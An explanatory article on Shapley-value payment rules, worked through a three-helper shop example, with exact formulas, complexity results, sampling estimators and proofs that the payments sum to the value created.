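# Shapley-value payment rules: paying each player an average marginal contribution

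## What problem does a Shapley-value payment rule solve?

A Shapley-value payment rule divides money among several people whose actions together produced it. Each person receives the average amount by which they raise the total when they join, taken over every order in which the group could have assembled. The rule is named after Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician who worked out the calculation in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. The calculation belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which the result depends on the choices of several people. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as a central concept of the part of game theory that deals with cooperation. Krell's *The Work*, a set of summaries of Shapley's papers, lists uses such as setting aircraft landing fees, sharing the costs of the Tennessee Valley Authority,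 and measuring how much control each shareholder has over a company.

A Shapley-value payment rule divides money among people when the value of one person's help depends on who else is helping. If one helper always brought in 12 and another always brought in 6, the payer could simply pay them 12 and 6. But a salesperson adds nothing when the shelf is empty and may add a lot when it is full. The payer then has two correct figures for the salesperson's contribution and has to settle on a single payment.

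### A shop with three helpers

Suppose a shop earns 100 with nobody's help. Three people, A, B and C, can each help or stay out. The owner cannot give them orders. The owner sees what they did and what the shop earned, and must then divide among them whatever they added to the 100. Earnings depend on who helps:

| Who helps | Shop's earnings | Added earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| A | 112 | 12 |
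| B | 106 | 6 |
| C | 100 | 0 |
| A and B | 124 | 24 |
| A and C | 118 | 18 |
| B and C | 106 | 6 |
| A, B and C | 136 | 36 |

C adds nothing alone or to B's work, but when A is already helping, C raises the added earnings from 12 to 18. Helping alone, A, B and C would add 12, 6 and 0, for a total of 18. The other 18 of the 36 exists only because they help at the same time.

Feldman, Tennenholtz and Weinstein (2018) gave this kind of problem a general form in *Distributed Signaling Games*. They were studying online advertising, where companies that hold data about web users decide how much of it to reveal before an auction, but they defined the payment rule for any game of the same type. Each participant, or *player*, has a finite set of possible actions, called *strategies*. One of these is the *null strategy*, which means contributing nothing. A helper in the shop would play it by staying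 out, and a company with data by staying silent.

A *strategy profile* $a$ lists one strategy for each player. The *value function* $v$ assigns a total value to every profile; for the shop, these values are in the middle column of the table. The profile in which everyone plays null is $\varnothing$, and in the shop $v(\varnothing)$ is 100. The *value created* is $v(a) - v(\varnothing)$, which is 136 − 100 = 36 when all three help.

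Players may well have more than two options. A might work the till, redo the window, or do both, and each of these would be a separate strategy with its own effect on earnings. Three players with two strategies each have eight possible profiles, which are the eight rows of the table, and with four strategies each they have 64.

Let $a$ be the profile that the players actually chose, and let $J$ be any set of the players. In the *restricted profile* $a_J$, the players in $J$ keep their strategies from $a$ and everybody else plays null. For example, if all three players help and $J$ consists of A and C, then in $a_J$ A and C help while B stays out, and $v(a_J)$ is 118. Restricted profiles let us define precisely what a player added, because they hold that player's action fixed and vary only which other players take part.

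A *payment rule* is a function that sets each player's payment from the value function and the strategies played. The Shapley rule uses the whole value function, so the owner needs to know not only the 136 in the till but also the other rows of the table, including what the shop would have earned with combinations of helpers that never occurred.

An owner who knew that much could instead pick the best profile, offer each player a token sum for playing the right part in it, and pay nothing otherwise. Feldman and colleagues reject this shortcut because the payer would have to know in advance what each player is able to do. In their market, once the companies have made their reports, the payer can work out how much revenue any subset of those reports would have brought, but cannot know beforehand which reports a company was in a position to make. The Shapley rule uses only the restricted profiles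 of the strategies that the players chose. For three players with four strategies each, that means at most eight of the 64 entries.

### Simpler ways to divide 36

The owner could split the 36 equally and pay 12 to each. This pays out exactly the full amount but ignores contribution. C gets as much as A, although earnings would fall by 30 without A and by only 12 without C. The problem is clearer if A stays out. B and C together add 6, which is what B adds alone, so an equal split pays C 3 for adding nothing. It also cuts B's pay from 6 to 3, which gives B a reason to keep C out of the shop.

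Paying each player what that player adds alone (12, 6 and 0) is no better. It does not distribute 18 of the 36, and it pays C nothing even though the shop would lose 12 without C's work.

The opposite approach is to ask what the shop would lose if one player dropped out while the others stayed. A *marginal contribution* is the change in value when a player joins a given set of players. The *last-in rule* pays each player their marginal contribution when they join after everyone else. Under this rule, A gets 36 − 6 = 30, B gets 36 − 18 = 18, and C gets 36 − 24 = 12.

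Each of these numbers fairly measures how much depends on that one person's decision. But they add up to 60, and the helpers have created only 36. An owner who kept the promise would finish with 136 − 60 = 76, which is less than with no help. The last-in rule pays too much in this shop because it counts the gains from joint work several times. The extra earnings that need both A and C would vanish if either left, so each of them gets credit for the full amount. When helpers duplicate one another, the rule pays too little. If two people could each do the whole of a job worth 10, both would receive nothing, since the job does not depend on either of them. Theorists still study the idea, and *Compensation Design* (2026) analyses a payment rule built on marginal contributions alongside a Shapley payment rule.

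Payments add up to the total if the players join one at a time and each is paid the change in earnings when they join. In alphabetical order, A brings in 12, B raises the added earnings from 12 to 24, and C raises them from 24 to 36, so each gets 12, which happens to match the equal split. In reverse order, C gets 0, B gets 6 and A gets 30. Both orders pay out exactly 36, but A's payment rises from 12 to 30 only because the order changed.

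Under the Shapley rule the owner pays A 20, B 11 and C 5, for a total of 36. Each payment is the average of the player's queue payments over all possible queues. It falls between what the player adds alone and what the player adds when joining last. A's 20 lies between 12 and 30, B's 11 between 6 and 18, and C's 5 between 0 and 12. C is paid despite adding nothing alone, because C's help raises earnings once A is there.

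### Efficiency and anonymity

*Efficiency* means that the payments sum exactly to the value created, and the last-in rule fails this requirement. *Anonymity* means that payments depend on what the players contribute and not on their names, and a fixed queue fails this one. The equal split meets both, so excluding it takes a further requirement. The usual list in *Advances in Value Theory* includes one that would exclude it, which is that a player who never contributes anything has a value of zero. In the version of the shop where A stays out, C is such a player.

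"Efficiency" here means only that the payments add up to the value created, whereas in most of economics it means that no possible gains have been missed. If A stays out and B and C help, the value created is 6, and the Shapley payments are 6 to B and 0 to C. The rule is efficient in this sense, even though the shop has missed the 30 that A would have added.

This use of "efficiency" comes from an older setting, in which theorists assumed that all the players would work together and asked only how to divide the proceeds. If the proceeds are already as large as they can be, dividing all of them wastes nothing. But when players choose among strategies, the size of the total depends on their choices, so a rule can pay out the whole total even when that total is smaller than it could be. Feldman and colleagues use the word both ways, writing "global efficiency" for the highest possible revenue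 and plain "efficiency" for payments that match the surplus. The literature on sharing costs has a less confusing term, "budget-balanced", used in works such as *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing Games* (2014).

A shop owner may object that an efficient rule gives away the entire gain, leaving no reason to accept help. Feldman and colleagues reply that the payer can share out a fixed fraction of the value created. With a fraction of one half, the helpers would receive 10, 5.5 and 2.5, and the shop would keep 18. Every payment shrinks in the same proportion, so whichever of two strategies paid a player more before scaling still pays more afterwards. Feldman and colleagues therefore treat full payout as representative of the other cases.

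### From coalition games to payment rules

Shapley's work grew out of the theory of coalition games, not an attempt to design a pay scheme. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern presented the first models of these games in 1944. The models specify only the total that each group of players, or coalition, can win by acting together, and leave out the moves of individual players. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) treats this cooperative approach as one of the two branches of game theory; the other deals with players who each choose their own strategy.

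Shapley (1951) derived a "value" for games with any number of players in *Notes on the N-Person Game — II*, a RAND memorandum, and in 1953 he published the paper from which most later work descends. The 1953 paper starts from a basic assumption of game theory, that players can put a worth on any prospect they face, including having to play a game. Without a way to work out what a game is worth to each player, the theory could handle only simple cases, where no game depends on the outcome of another. Shapley's value gives each player a number for that worth, which can be calculated before play begins. According to *Introduction to the Shapley value* (1988), later writers derived the same function from different assumptions, and found families of related functions by relaxing some of the original ones.

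In an example from Shapley's *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), two traders each own a right-hand glove, a third owns a left-hand glove, and a matched pair sells for one dollar. The Shapley value gives about 67 cents to the owner of the left glove and about 17 cents to each of the others. Under pure competition, the right gloves would sell for nothing because there are more of them than left gloves. Shapley interpreted the difference as some credit for the bargaining power of the more numerous side. He used the value to estimate how strong each trader's position is, and no one in the example is paid according to a rule.

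Researchers gradually extended the Shapley value to games with strategies. Ui (2000), in *A Shapley value representation of potential games*, proved that a game has a potential function if and only if its payoffs coincide with the Shapley values of a particular class of coalition games, with one coalition game for each strategy profile. A potential function is a single function whose change equals the gain of any player who alone switches strategy. *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (2010) studied players who choose which party to join and then receive a Shapley-value share of that party's profit. Feldman and colleagues turned the idea into a payment rule for players with any finite number of strategies and any value function.

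In a coalition game, a player is either in a group or out of it, and the game is fixed. In their restatement, players choose strategies, and each profile $a$ generates its own coalition game, in which the group $J$ is worth $v(a_J) - v(\varnothing)$. If A moves from the till to the window, A changes the table of group values from which the owner calculates everybody's pay.

Members of a coalition can pay one another, whereas Feldman and colleagues assume that only the payer makes transfers.

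The payment rule also defines a group's worth differently from Shapley's 1967 paper, which took it to be the amount the group can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. That definition counts the harm that outsiders might inflict on the group. Shapley had to assume that carrying out the worst threats would barely hurt the threateners, since otherwise the figures would be too low. Under the payment rule, outsiders play null, so a player who could ruin the shop and threatens to do so gets nothing extra for it. Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) uses a different extension of the value to strategic games, which goes back to Nash, Shapley and Harsanyi and does count each player's ability to threaten the others.

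A payment, unlike an evaluation, gives people a reason to act. C earns 5 by helping when A and B both help, but 0 when only B does. If helping takes C even a little effort, C's best choice depends on whether A helps.

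## How is each payment calculated?

To calculate the payments, the shop's owner lists every order in which the three helpers could have joined. In each order, the owner credits each helper with the increase in earnings when that helper joins. Each helper's payment is the average of their credits across all the orders. The orders are imaginary, so all three helpers may have started work at the same time, and arriving early doesn't increase a helper's payment.

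Suppose $n$ players have chosen the profile $a$. They can line up in $n!$ orders, where $n!$ is the product $n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$. Three players have 6 orders and five players have 120. For a given order $\sigma$, let $P_i^\sigma$ stand for the set of players who come before player $i$. The payment to player $i$ is

$$\Pi_i(a) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\left[v\big(a_{P_i^\sigma\cup\{i\}}\big) - v\big(a_{P_i^\sigma}\big)\right].$$

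This is the *random-order form* of the rule. The expression in square brackets is player $i$'s marginal contribution to the players already present, and the factor $1/n!$ turns the sum over all orders into an average. The 100 that the shop earns without help appears in both terms of every bracket and cancels, so the owner can work with added earnings.

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
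|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 66 | 30 |
| Average | 20 | 11 | 5 |

In the order B, C, A, B arrives first at the shop and adds 6. C joins B and adds nothing. A then raises the added earnings from 6 to 36 and gets credit for 30. C earns something only in the three orders in which A has already arrived. Each row adds up to 36, so the players' averages also add up to 36.

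### From orders to sets

A's credit is 30 in both the order B, C, A and the order C, B, A, because what A adds depends on who is already in the shop, not on the order they arrived in. An owner who works through every order therefore repeats the same calculations, and the repetition grows quickly with the number of players. With 10 players, a given player joins the same three people in 4,320 different orders.

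It is quicker to calculate each difference once and count how often it occurs. Fix a player $i$ and a set $J$ of other players. An order puts exactly $J$ before $i$ when the members of $J$ come first, then $i$, then everybody else. The members of $J$ can line up among themselves in $|J|!$ ways, where $|J|$ is the number of players in $J$, and the $n-|J|-1$ players after $i$ can line up in $(n-|J|-1)!$ ways. So $|J|!\,(n-|J|-1)!$ of the $n!$ orders give player $i$ the same credit. Writing $N$ for the set of all players, the average becomes

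$$\Pi_i(a) = \sum_{J\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|J|!\,(n-|J|-1)!}{n!}\left[v\big(a_{J\cup\{i\}}\big) - v\big(a_J\big)\right].$$

This is the *subset-weighted form*. The fraction is the weight of $J$, and it equals the probability that exactly the players in $J$ come before $i$ in a random order. The regrouping changes no payment. For A in the shop, four sets can come first: nobody, B, C, or both. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and A's payment is

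$$\frac{12}{3} + \frac{18}{6} + \frac{18}{6} + \frac{30}{3} = 4 + 3 + 3 + 10 = 20.$$

The weights of all the sets that could precede a player sum to 1, as they should in an average. Among the $n-1$ other players there are $\frac{(n-1)!}{k!\,(n-1-k)!}$ sets of size $k$, each with weight $\frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}$. Each of the $n$ possible sizes, from 0 to $n-1$, therefore has a total weight of $\frac{(n-1)!}{n!} = \frac{1}{n}$. The sizes have equal weight because a player is equally likely to take any position in a random order.

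The payment can also be calculated as an average of averages, a version that *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2013) gives alongside the other two. B adds 6 to an empty shop. With one other person there, B adds 12 if it is A and 6 if it is C, which averages 9. With both there, B adds 18. The mean of 6, 9 and 18 is 11, which is B's payment.

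If the owner took an unweighted average of the four possible contributions, A would get 19.5, B 10.5 and C 4.5. These total 34.5, leaving 1.5 of the 36 unpaid. The Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, uses the same unweighted average. In a large group, the weighted and unweighted averages can differ a great deal. With 20 players, 524,288 sets could precede any one player, and more than a third of them have nine or ten members. Only one is empty, so what the player adds alone counts for very little in the unweighted average, whereas it has 5% of the weight under the Shapley rule.

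### When a player switches strategy

Feldman and colleagues switch between the two equivalent forms depending on the question. Averaging over orders makes it easier to add up all the players' payments, because the credits in each order sum to the value created. Averaging over sets makes it easier to analyze a single player who is considering a different action.

Suppose A has been working the till and considers redoing the window instead, while B and C carry on as before. Call the new profile $a'$. A's payment in either case involves the values of groups without A, and these are the same in both, because A plays null in them whatever A really chose. They cancel, and the change in A's payment is

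$$\Pi_A(a') - \Pi_A(a) = \sum_{J\subseteq N\setminus\{A\}} \frac{|J|!\,(n-|J|-1)!}{n!}\left[v\big(a'_{J\cup\{A\}}\big) - v\big(a_{J\cup\{A\}}\big)\right].$$

Suppose that with A at the window, the added earnings would be 10 for A alone, 20 for A and B, 22 for A and C, and 42 for all three. The changes from the till are −2, −4, +4 and +6. Weighted by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, they sum to 4/3, so the switch would raise A's pay from 20 to about 21.33. To calculate this change, the owner doesn't need to know what B and C would add without A.

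B and C would also be paid more for the same work. B's pay would rise from 11 to about 11.33 and C's from 5 to about 9.33, because A now gets more out of C's help.

### The cost of an exact answer

With three players, either form can be calculated by hand in a few minutes. Twenty players can be ordered in about $2.4\times10^{18}$ ways, and a computer that processed a billion orders a second would need 77 years to go through them. The subset-weighted form needs only the values of the $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible groups, and the same values can be used for all 20 payments.

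Calculating a million values may still take too long. If each one takes a tenth of a second, the full list for 20 players takes 29 hours. Every extra player doubles the time, so 30 players would take more than three years. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods such as the Shapley value for explaining machine-learning predictions, says exact calculation is generally infeasible above about 20 players. The last-in rule needs far less calculation. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman point out in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) that it takes two values per player, the total with that player and the total without.

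A payer who can learn about the value function only by evaluating groups one at a time must evaluate every group to be sure of exact payments, because each group's value enters at least one player's payment with a nonzero weight. But many games have a short description, and a payer might hope that this makes the calculation short too.

A voter's Shapley payment is often not proportional to their weight. In a *weighted voting game*, each voter has a weight, and a group wins if its weights add up to at least a fixed quota. If a winning group is worth 1 and a losing group 0, each voter's Shapley payment is the share of all possible orders of the voters in which that voter is *pivotal*, meaning that their weight brings the running total up to the quota. Political scientists call this the Shapley–Shubik power index. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008)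 gives the example of weights 8, 7 and 2 with a quota of 9. Any two of these voters win together and none wins alone, so each receives one third, even though the first has four times the weight of the last.

Such a game can be described in one line, but calculating the index requires counting sets of voters. A voter of weight $w$ is pivotal after $J$ when the total weight of $J$ is below the quota $q$ but at least $q-w$, and nobody knows a quick way to count such sets when the weights are large. In 1994 Deng and Papadimitriou proved that the problem is complete for #P ("sharp P"), the class of problems that involve counting a puzzle's solutions. A fast method for the index would therefore give a fast method for every problem in that class. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra strengthened the result by proving that any of these counting problems can be encoded as a single voting game, so that one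 voter's unscaled index gives the answer without looking back at the original problem. They also studied the seemingly easier problem of deciding which of two voting games gives a player more power, as an airline might do when choosing between two alliances. This problem is complete for the class PP, which contains all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

The same difficulty arises in other games. Szczepański (2015), in *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures*, proves that for connectivity games, which are played on networks, calculating the Shapley value is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in #P. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) proves hardness for a game of packing items under a weight limit. It also describes the technique behind most such proofs, which is to build a family of related games, calculate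 a player's Shapley value in each, and use these values to solve for the number of sets one wanted to count.

Settling for an estimate within some percentage of the true payment doesn't help either. According to *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025), approximating the Shapley–Shubik index within a constant factor is intractable unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) gives a simple argument for why percentage guarantees are too much to ask. It considers a value function that is zero for every group except possibly one. If that group has a non-zero value, its members have non-zero payments; otherwise, all payments are zero. Guaranteeing an estimate within a constant factor requires distinguishing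 these two cases, which in effect means finding that group.

Missing the group makes little difference in money. With 20 players and an exceptional group of ten worth 100, each member's correct payment is about 0.00005. Paying zero instead is an infinitely large error as a ratio but a negligible one in money. Useful guarantees therefore limit the error in money.

#### Games with a quick exact answer

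Some value functions have a structure that shortens the calculation. The simplest case is a game with many interchangeable players. If the $n$ players fall into $m$ types, a group's value depends only on how many players of each type it contains, and *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (2026) gives the number of steps as roughly $n^m$ instead of $2^n$. For the UN Security Council, whose two types are permanent and rotating members, that cuts about 30,000 steps to about 65. For a supply chain with 100 firms of three types, the calculation takes about a million steps instead of $2^{100}$, a 31-digit number.

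Payments in voting games are manageable to compute when the quota is a small number. The formula weights each set of voters by its size alone, so instead of listing the sets, a program can keep a table of how many sets have each size and total voting weight, and update it as it adds each voter. A method of this kind by Uno, cited in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, takes about $n^2q$ steps for all voters, which is 50 million for 100 voters and a quota of 5,000. Bankruptcy games, in which creditors divide an estate $E$ that cannot cover their claims, are similarly manageable when $E$ is small. *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games* (2025) proves that a decision version of the problem is NP-complete, and also gives a method that takes about $n^2E$ steps per creditor when all the amounts are whole numbers.

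Another shortcut replaces orders with arrival times, an idea that goes back to Owen in 1972. Let each player arrive at an independent random moment between 0 and 1. All orders are then equally likely, and if player $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other player has already come with probability $t$. In the shop, when A arrives at time $t$ the average contribution is

$$12(1-t)^2 + 18\cdot 2t(1-t) + 30t^2 = 12 + 12t + 6t^2,$$

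and its average over all $t$ from 0 to 1 is $12 + 6 + 2 = 20$.

This is useful in a *product game*, where each player multiplies the value by a fixed factor. At time $t$, a player with factor $u$ has on average multiplied the value by $1-t+tu$, so the expected value of the group that $i$ joins is a product of $n-1$ such terms and can be calculated without listing the groups. If the value starts at 1, and one player doubles it and another triples it, the first receives the average of $1+2t$ over $t$ from 0 to 1, which is 2, and the second receives 3. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) calculates all the payments in such games in a number of steps that grows with the square of $n$.

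### Sampling the orders

If the value function has no such structure, the payer can estimate the payments from a random sample of orders, because each payment is an average over all orders. In the procedure of Maleki and colleagues, the payer draws an order at random, adds the players one by one, and records each player's marginal contribution. After $k$ orders, the payer divides each player's total by $k$ to estimate the payments. Each order gives a marginal contribution for every player, so the players don't need separate samples.

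Suppose the shop's owner draws only two orders, ABC and ACB. The estimates are 12 for A, 15 for B and 9 for C. They are poor because A came first both times, but they still add up to 36. Sampling errors can shift money from one player to another, but they never change the total.

How many orders are enough? Let $r$ be the range of a player's marginal contributions, the largest minus the smallest. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the sum of $k$ independent quantities can stray from its expected value when each has a range of at most $r$. Applied to the average of $k$ sampled contributions, it gives

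$$\Pr\big(|\hat\Pi_i - \Pi_i| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2k\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right),$$

where $\hat\Pi_i$ is the estimate and $\varepsilon$ is the error that the payer will tolerate. If the payer accepts a probability $\delta$ of a larger error, setting the right-hand side to at most $\delta$ and solving for $k$ gives

$$k \ge \frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $r = 100$, $\varepsilon = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 738 orders. For 20 players, this requires about 14,000 evaluations of the value function, a little over 1% of the full list. The number of players does not appear in the formula, so 738 orders would also be enough for 100 players if the range stayed the same. Halving the tolerated error to 2.5 quadruples the requirement to 2,952 orders. Cutting $\delta$ to 0.01 instead raises it only to 1,060.

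The guarantee covers one player at a time, so with 20 players, each with a 5% chance of a large error, one payment could well be badly off. To get all 20 payments within 5 of the correct amounts with 95% probability, the payer can divide $\delta$ by 20, which raises the number of orders to 1,337.

The formula also allows for the worst case within the range, so it can greatly overestimate the number of orders needed. A's contributions in the shop run from 12 to 30, so by this formula, estimating A's payment to within 1 with 95% confidence would take 598 orders, although the game has only six. Maleki and colleagues give a second formula for payers who know the variance $\sigma^2$ of the contributions, which measures how widely they spread around their average: $k \ge \sigma^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$. If the contributions range over 100 but mostly cluster, with $\sigma = 10$, 80 orders are enough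 to estimate the payment to within 5 with 95% confidence. With the same range, the first formula requires fewer orders when $\sigma$ is above about 30.

Both formulas need a fact about the contributions that the payer may not know, though it is sometimes easy to get. *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) applies the range formula to Italy's national research assessment, where each participant's range is the value they could obtain alone minus their last-in contribution. The payer can calculate both numbers before drawing any orders.

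Maleki and colleagues also propose sampling groups of each size separately. Since every size has the same total weight, the payer can estimate a player's average contribution to groups of each size and then take the plain mean of those estimates. This improves accuracy most when a player's contribution depends mostly on how many people are already in the group.

If two players contribute exactly the same, their correct payments are equal, but payments estimated from sampled orders will usually differ slightly. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) reports this problem when dividing credit among seven sources of materials data, two of which had identical exact values. Sampling more orders cannot establish which of the two ranks higher, because their exact values are equal.

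### Better estimators

Plain sampling draws each order independently. Following each order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. A's marginal contribution is 12 in the order A, B, C and 30 in the reverse, an average of 21. The other two pairs of opposite orders give A averages of 21 and 18. Any one pair puts the estimate within 2 of the correct 20, while a single order can miss by 10.

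An order and its reverse involve groups that are complements of each other, such as A alone and B with C. Researchers had long sampled groups in such pairs because it worked, and Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explained why. The payments depend only on the difference between each group's value and the value of its complement. Collecting the terms of the subset-weighted form accordingly gives

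$$\Pi_i(a) = \sum_{J\ni i}\frac{(|J|-1)!\,(n-|J|)!}{n!}\left[v(a_J) - v(a_{N\setminus J})\right],$$

where the sum runs over the groups that include $i$. For A the differences are 12 − 6, 24 − 0, 18 − 6 and 36 − 0, and the payment is $6/3 + 24/6 + 12/6 + 36/3 = 20$ once more. If A alone added 4 more than in the table, and B and C together also added 4 more, nobody's payment would change.

Pairing does not always reduce the error. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) proves that, for a broad family of estimators, it helps whenever the value of a group times the value of its complement is positive on average. A shop where help never lowers earnings meets that condition, provided that some group and its complement both add something. The paper also gives a guarantee for the combined error of all the payments (the square root of the summed squared errors). The number of evaluations needed to keep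 this error below $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $n$, while a player-by-player argument like the one above gives growth faster than $n^2$. However, the constants are large. For 20 players, values of up to 100, a combined error of 5 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 730,000 evaluations, compared with 1,048,576 for the exact answer. The result is therefore more useful for large games.

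The most accurate estimators learn an approximate value function from a sample, then calculate the exact payments for that approximation. They build on a 1988 result that the shop's table can illustrate. Suppose the owner sets one fixed price per helper, with the three prices totalling 36, and predicts any group's added earnings by summing its members' prices. The prices that best fit the table, by a suitably weighted sum of squared errors, are exactly the Shapley payments. With three players the weights are all equal. The Shapley payments of 20, 11 and 5 leave a sum of squared errors of 312, compared with 540 for an equal split of 12 each. A payer who cannot evaluate every group can fit the prices to a sample of groups.

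A function that only gives each player a price misses the effects of players working together, so OddSHAP, a method by Fumagalli and colleagues, fits a richer one. It samples groups in complementary pairs and uses a quick decision-tree model to find which combinations of players seem to matter. It then fits a function with terms for those combinations, leaving out every term that cannot affect the payments. The estimated payments always sum exactly to the total.

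OddSHAP was tested on eight machine learning games with 14 to 101 players. The "players" are the pieces of information a model uses, and the value is the model's output when it has only some of them. No one is paid in these games, but the arithmetic is the same. With about 100 evaluations per player, OddSHAP had the best average rank of 11 methods. In the largest game, with 11,126 evaluations, its mean squared error was 0.13, against 2.7 for sampling orders, so its typical error was between four and five times smaller. With 10,000 evaluations, its mean squared error was 6 to 62 times lower than that of a method that fits only a price for each player.

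A rival method was more accurate than OddSHAP in some games because it assumed that combinations of five or more players never matter. In a game with 30 players, its mean squared error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's. In a game built on a language model, where larger combinations did matter, its error was about 35 times OddSHAP's. A payer with reliable knowledge of how people work together can use it to reduce the number of evaluations, but a wrong assumption can make the estimates much less accurate.

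All of these methods decide how to sample before seeing any values. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead chooses each group based on earlier results. It uses a statistical model to estimate the value of every group not yet evaluated and the uncertainty of each estimate, then evaluates the group that should most reduce the uncertainty about the payments. This saves evaluations but takes a lot of computing between them, up to 23 hours for one run of 2,048 evaluations.

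In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) made this 233 to 1,634 times faster with about the same accuracy, partly by modelling only the differences between complementary groups. Across 14 games with 14 to 111 players, their method had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it sometimes needed only about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP to reach the same accuracy. OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner when an evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, because choosing then takes longer than evaluating. Their method is faster when an evaluation takes a tenth of a second or more. Other methods were more accurate on some games with at most 20 players, and Rundel and colleagues do not know which features of those games are responsible.

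When estimates are used to pay people, bias matters as well as the size of the errors. A randomly sampled order gives each player the correct payment on average, whatever strategies the players have chosen. Even if an owner paid by a single random order, a helper who cared only about average pay would have the same incentives as under the exact rule, though the helper's actual pay would vary widely. Methods that fit a model do not guarantee this. Fumagalli and colleagues prove only that OddSHAP's estimates reach the exact payments as the sample grows to include every group. At realistic sample sizes, its errors are much smaller than those from sampling orders, but they might consistently favour one player over another.

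## Why do the payments add up exactly to the value created?

The payments add up because the credits in every single order add up. In the order B, C, A, the shop's earnings go from 100 to 106, stay at 106 and then reach 136. The three credits sum to

$$(106-100)+(106-106)+(136-106)=136-100=36.$$

Each earnings level between the first and the last is added once, as the level after an arrival, and subtracted once, as the level before the next arrival. These terms cancel, so the sum *telescopes*. The order C, A, B has different intermediate levels, 100 and 118, but it also starts at 100 and ends at 136, so its credits total 36 too.

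The same cancellation happens with any number of players. Let the players arrive in the order $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_n$, and let $J_k$ be the set of the first $k$ of them, so that $J_0$ is empty and $J_n$ contains everyone. The credits in this order sum to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[v(a_{J_k})-v(a_{J_{k-1}})\right]=v(a)-v(\varnothing).$$

Feldman and colleagues extend the result from one order to the payments by changing the sequence of the additions. The rule averages each player's credits over all orders, and the payer then adds up the players' payments. Adding up the credits within each order first, and then averaging over the orders, gives the same total. Each order's credits add up to $v(a)-v(\varnothing)$, so the average over all $n!$ orders is also $v(a)-v(\varnothing)$. Payments based on a sample of orders also add up exactly, because every sampled order has the same total.

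The proof assumes nothing about the value function, so it also covers players who lower the value. Feldman and colleagues describe a website that auctions an advertising slot. One data company knows the visitor's gender, and another knows whether the visitor is in the United States. The slot earns \$25 if neither company reveals its information and \$50 if one does. If both do, it earns nothing, because only one advertiser wants each exact type of visitor and the winner pays the second-highest bid. A company therefore adds 25 if it comes first and −50 if it comes second, an average of −12.50, so each company would owe the website \$12.50. The two payments sum to −25, which is the change from 25 to 0. If extra players never lower the value, no player's contribution is negative in any order, and *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026) points out that the payments then divide the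 total into shares that are all zero or more.

### What the owner keeps

The payments sum to the increase over the baseline, so an owner who pays them in full ends up with $v(a)-[v(a)-v(\varnothing)]=v(\varnothing)$. In the shop that is 100, regardless of how much the helpers add. The website in the auction example also ends up with its original \$25, because the companies cover the loss.

An owner can still make a profit by paying each helper a fixed fraction of the payment the rule gives them. Taking a flat fee first works less well. With a fee of 18, the owner would have 18 left to share when all three help, but −12 when only B and C do.

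### The same result from the values of groups

The subset-weighted form gives a second proof, which also shows how each group's value affects the payments. We sum that formula over all players and collect every term that contains $v(a_J)$ for a fixed group $J$.

The value $v(a_J)$ enters a member's payment with a plus sign, because the member completes $J$ by joining the rest of it. The weight of that smaller group is $\frac{(|J|-1)!\,(n-|J|)!}{n!}$. There are $|J|$ members, so the positive terms add up to

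$$|J|\cdot\frac{(|J|-1)!\,(n-|J|)!}{n!}=\frac{|J|!\,(n-|J|)!}{n!}.$$

For a player outside $J$, the same value enters with a minus sign, as the level before that player joins. Each of the $n-|J|$ outsiders has the weight $\frac{|J|!\,(n-|J|-1)!}{n!}$, so the negative terms add up to

$$(n-|J|)\cdot\frac{|J|!\,(n-|J|-1)!}{n!}=\frac{|J|!\,(n-|J|)!}{n!}.$$

For every group $J$ except the empty group and the full group, the positive and negative parts are equal, so $v(a_J)$ drops out of the total. The empty group has no members, so only the negative part remains, and it equals 1. The full group has no outsiders, so only the positive part remains, and it also equals 1. The total is therefore $v(a)-v(\varnothing)$.

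In the shop, the value of A and B together has weight 1/6 in A's payment, 1/6 in B's and −1/3 in C's. If A and B could add 30 without C instead of 24, A and B would each get 1 more and C would get 2 less. A mistake about what a partial group would have earned therefore changes how the money is split between the helpers, but the total stays at 36.

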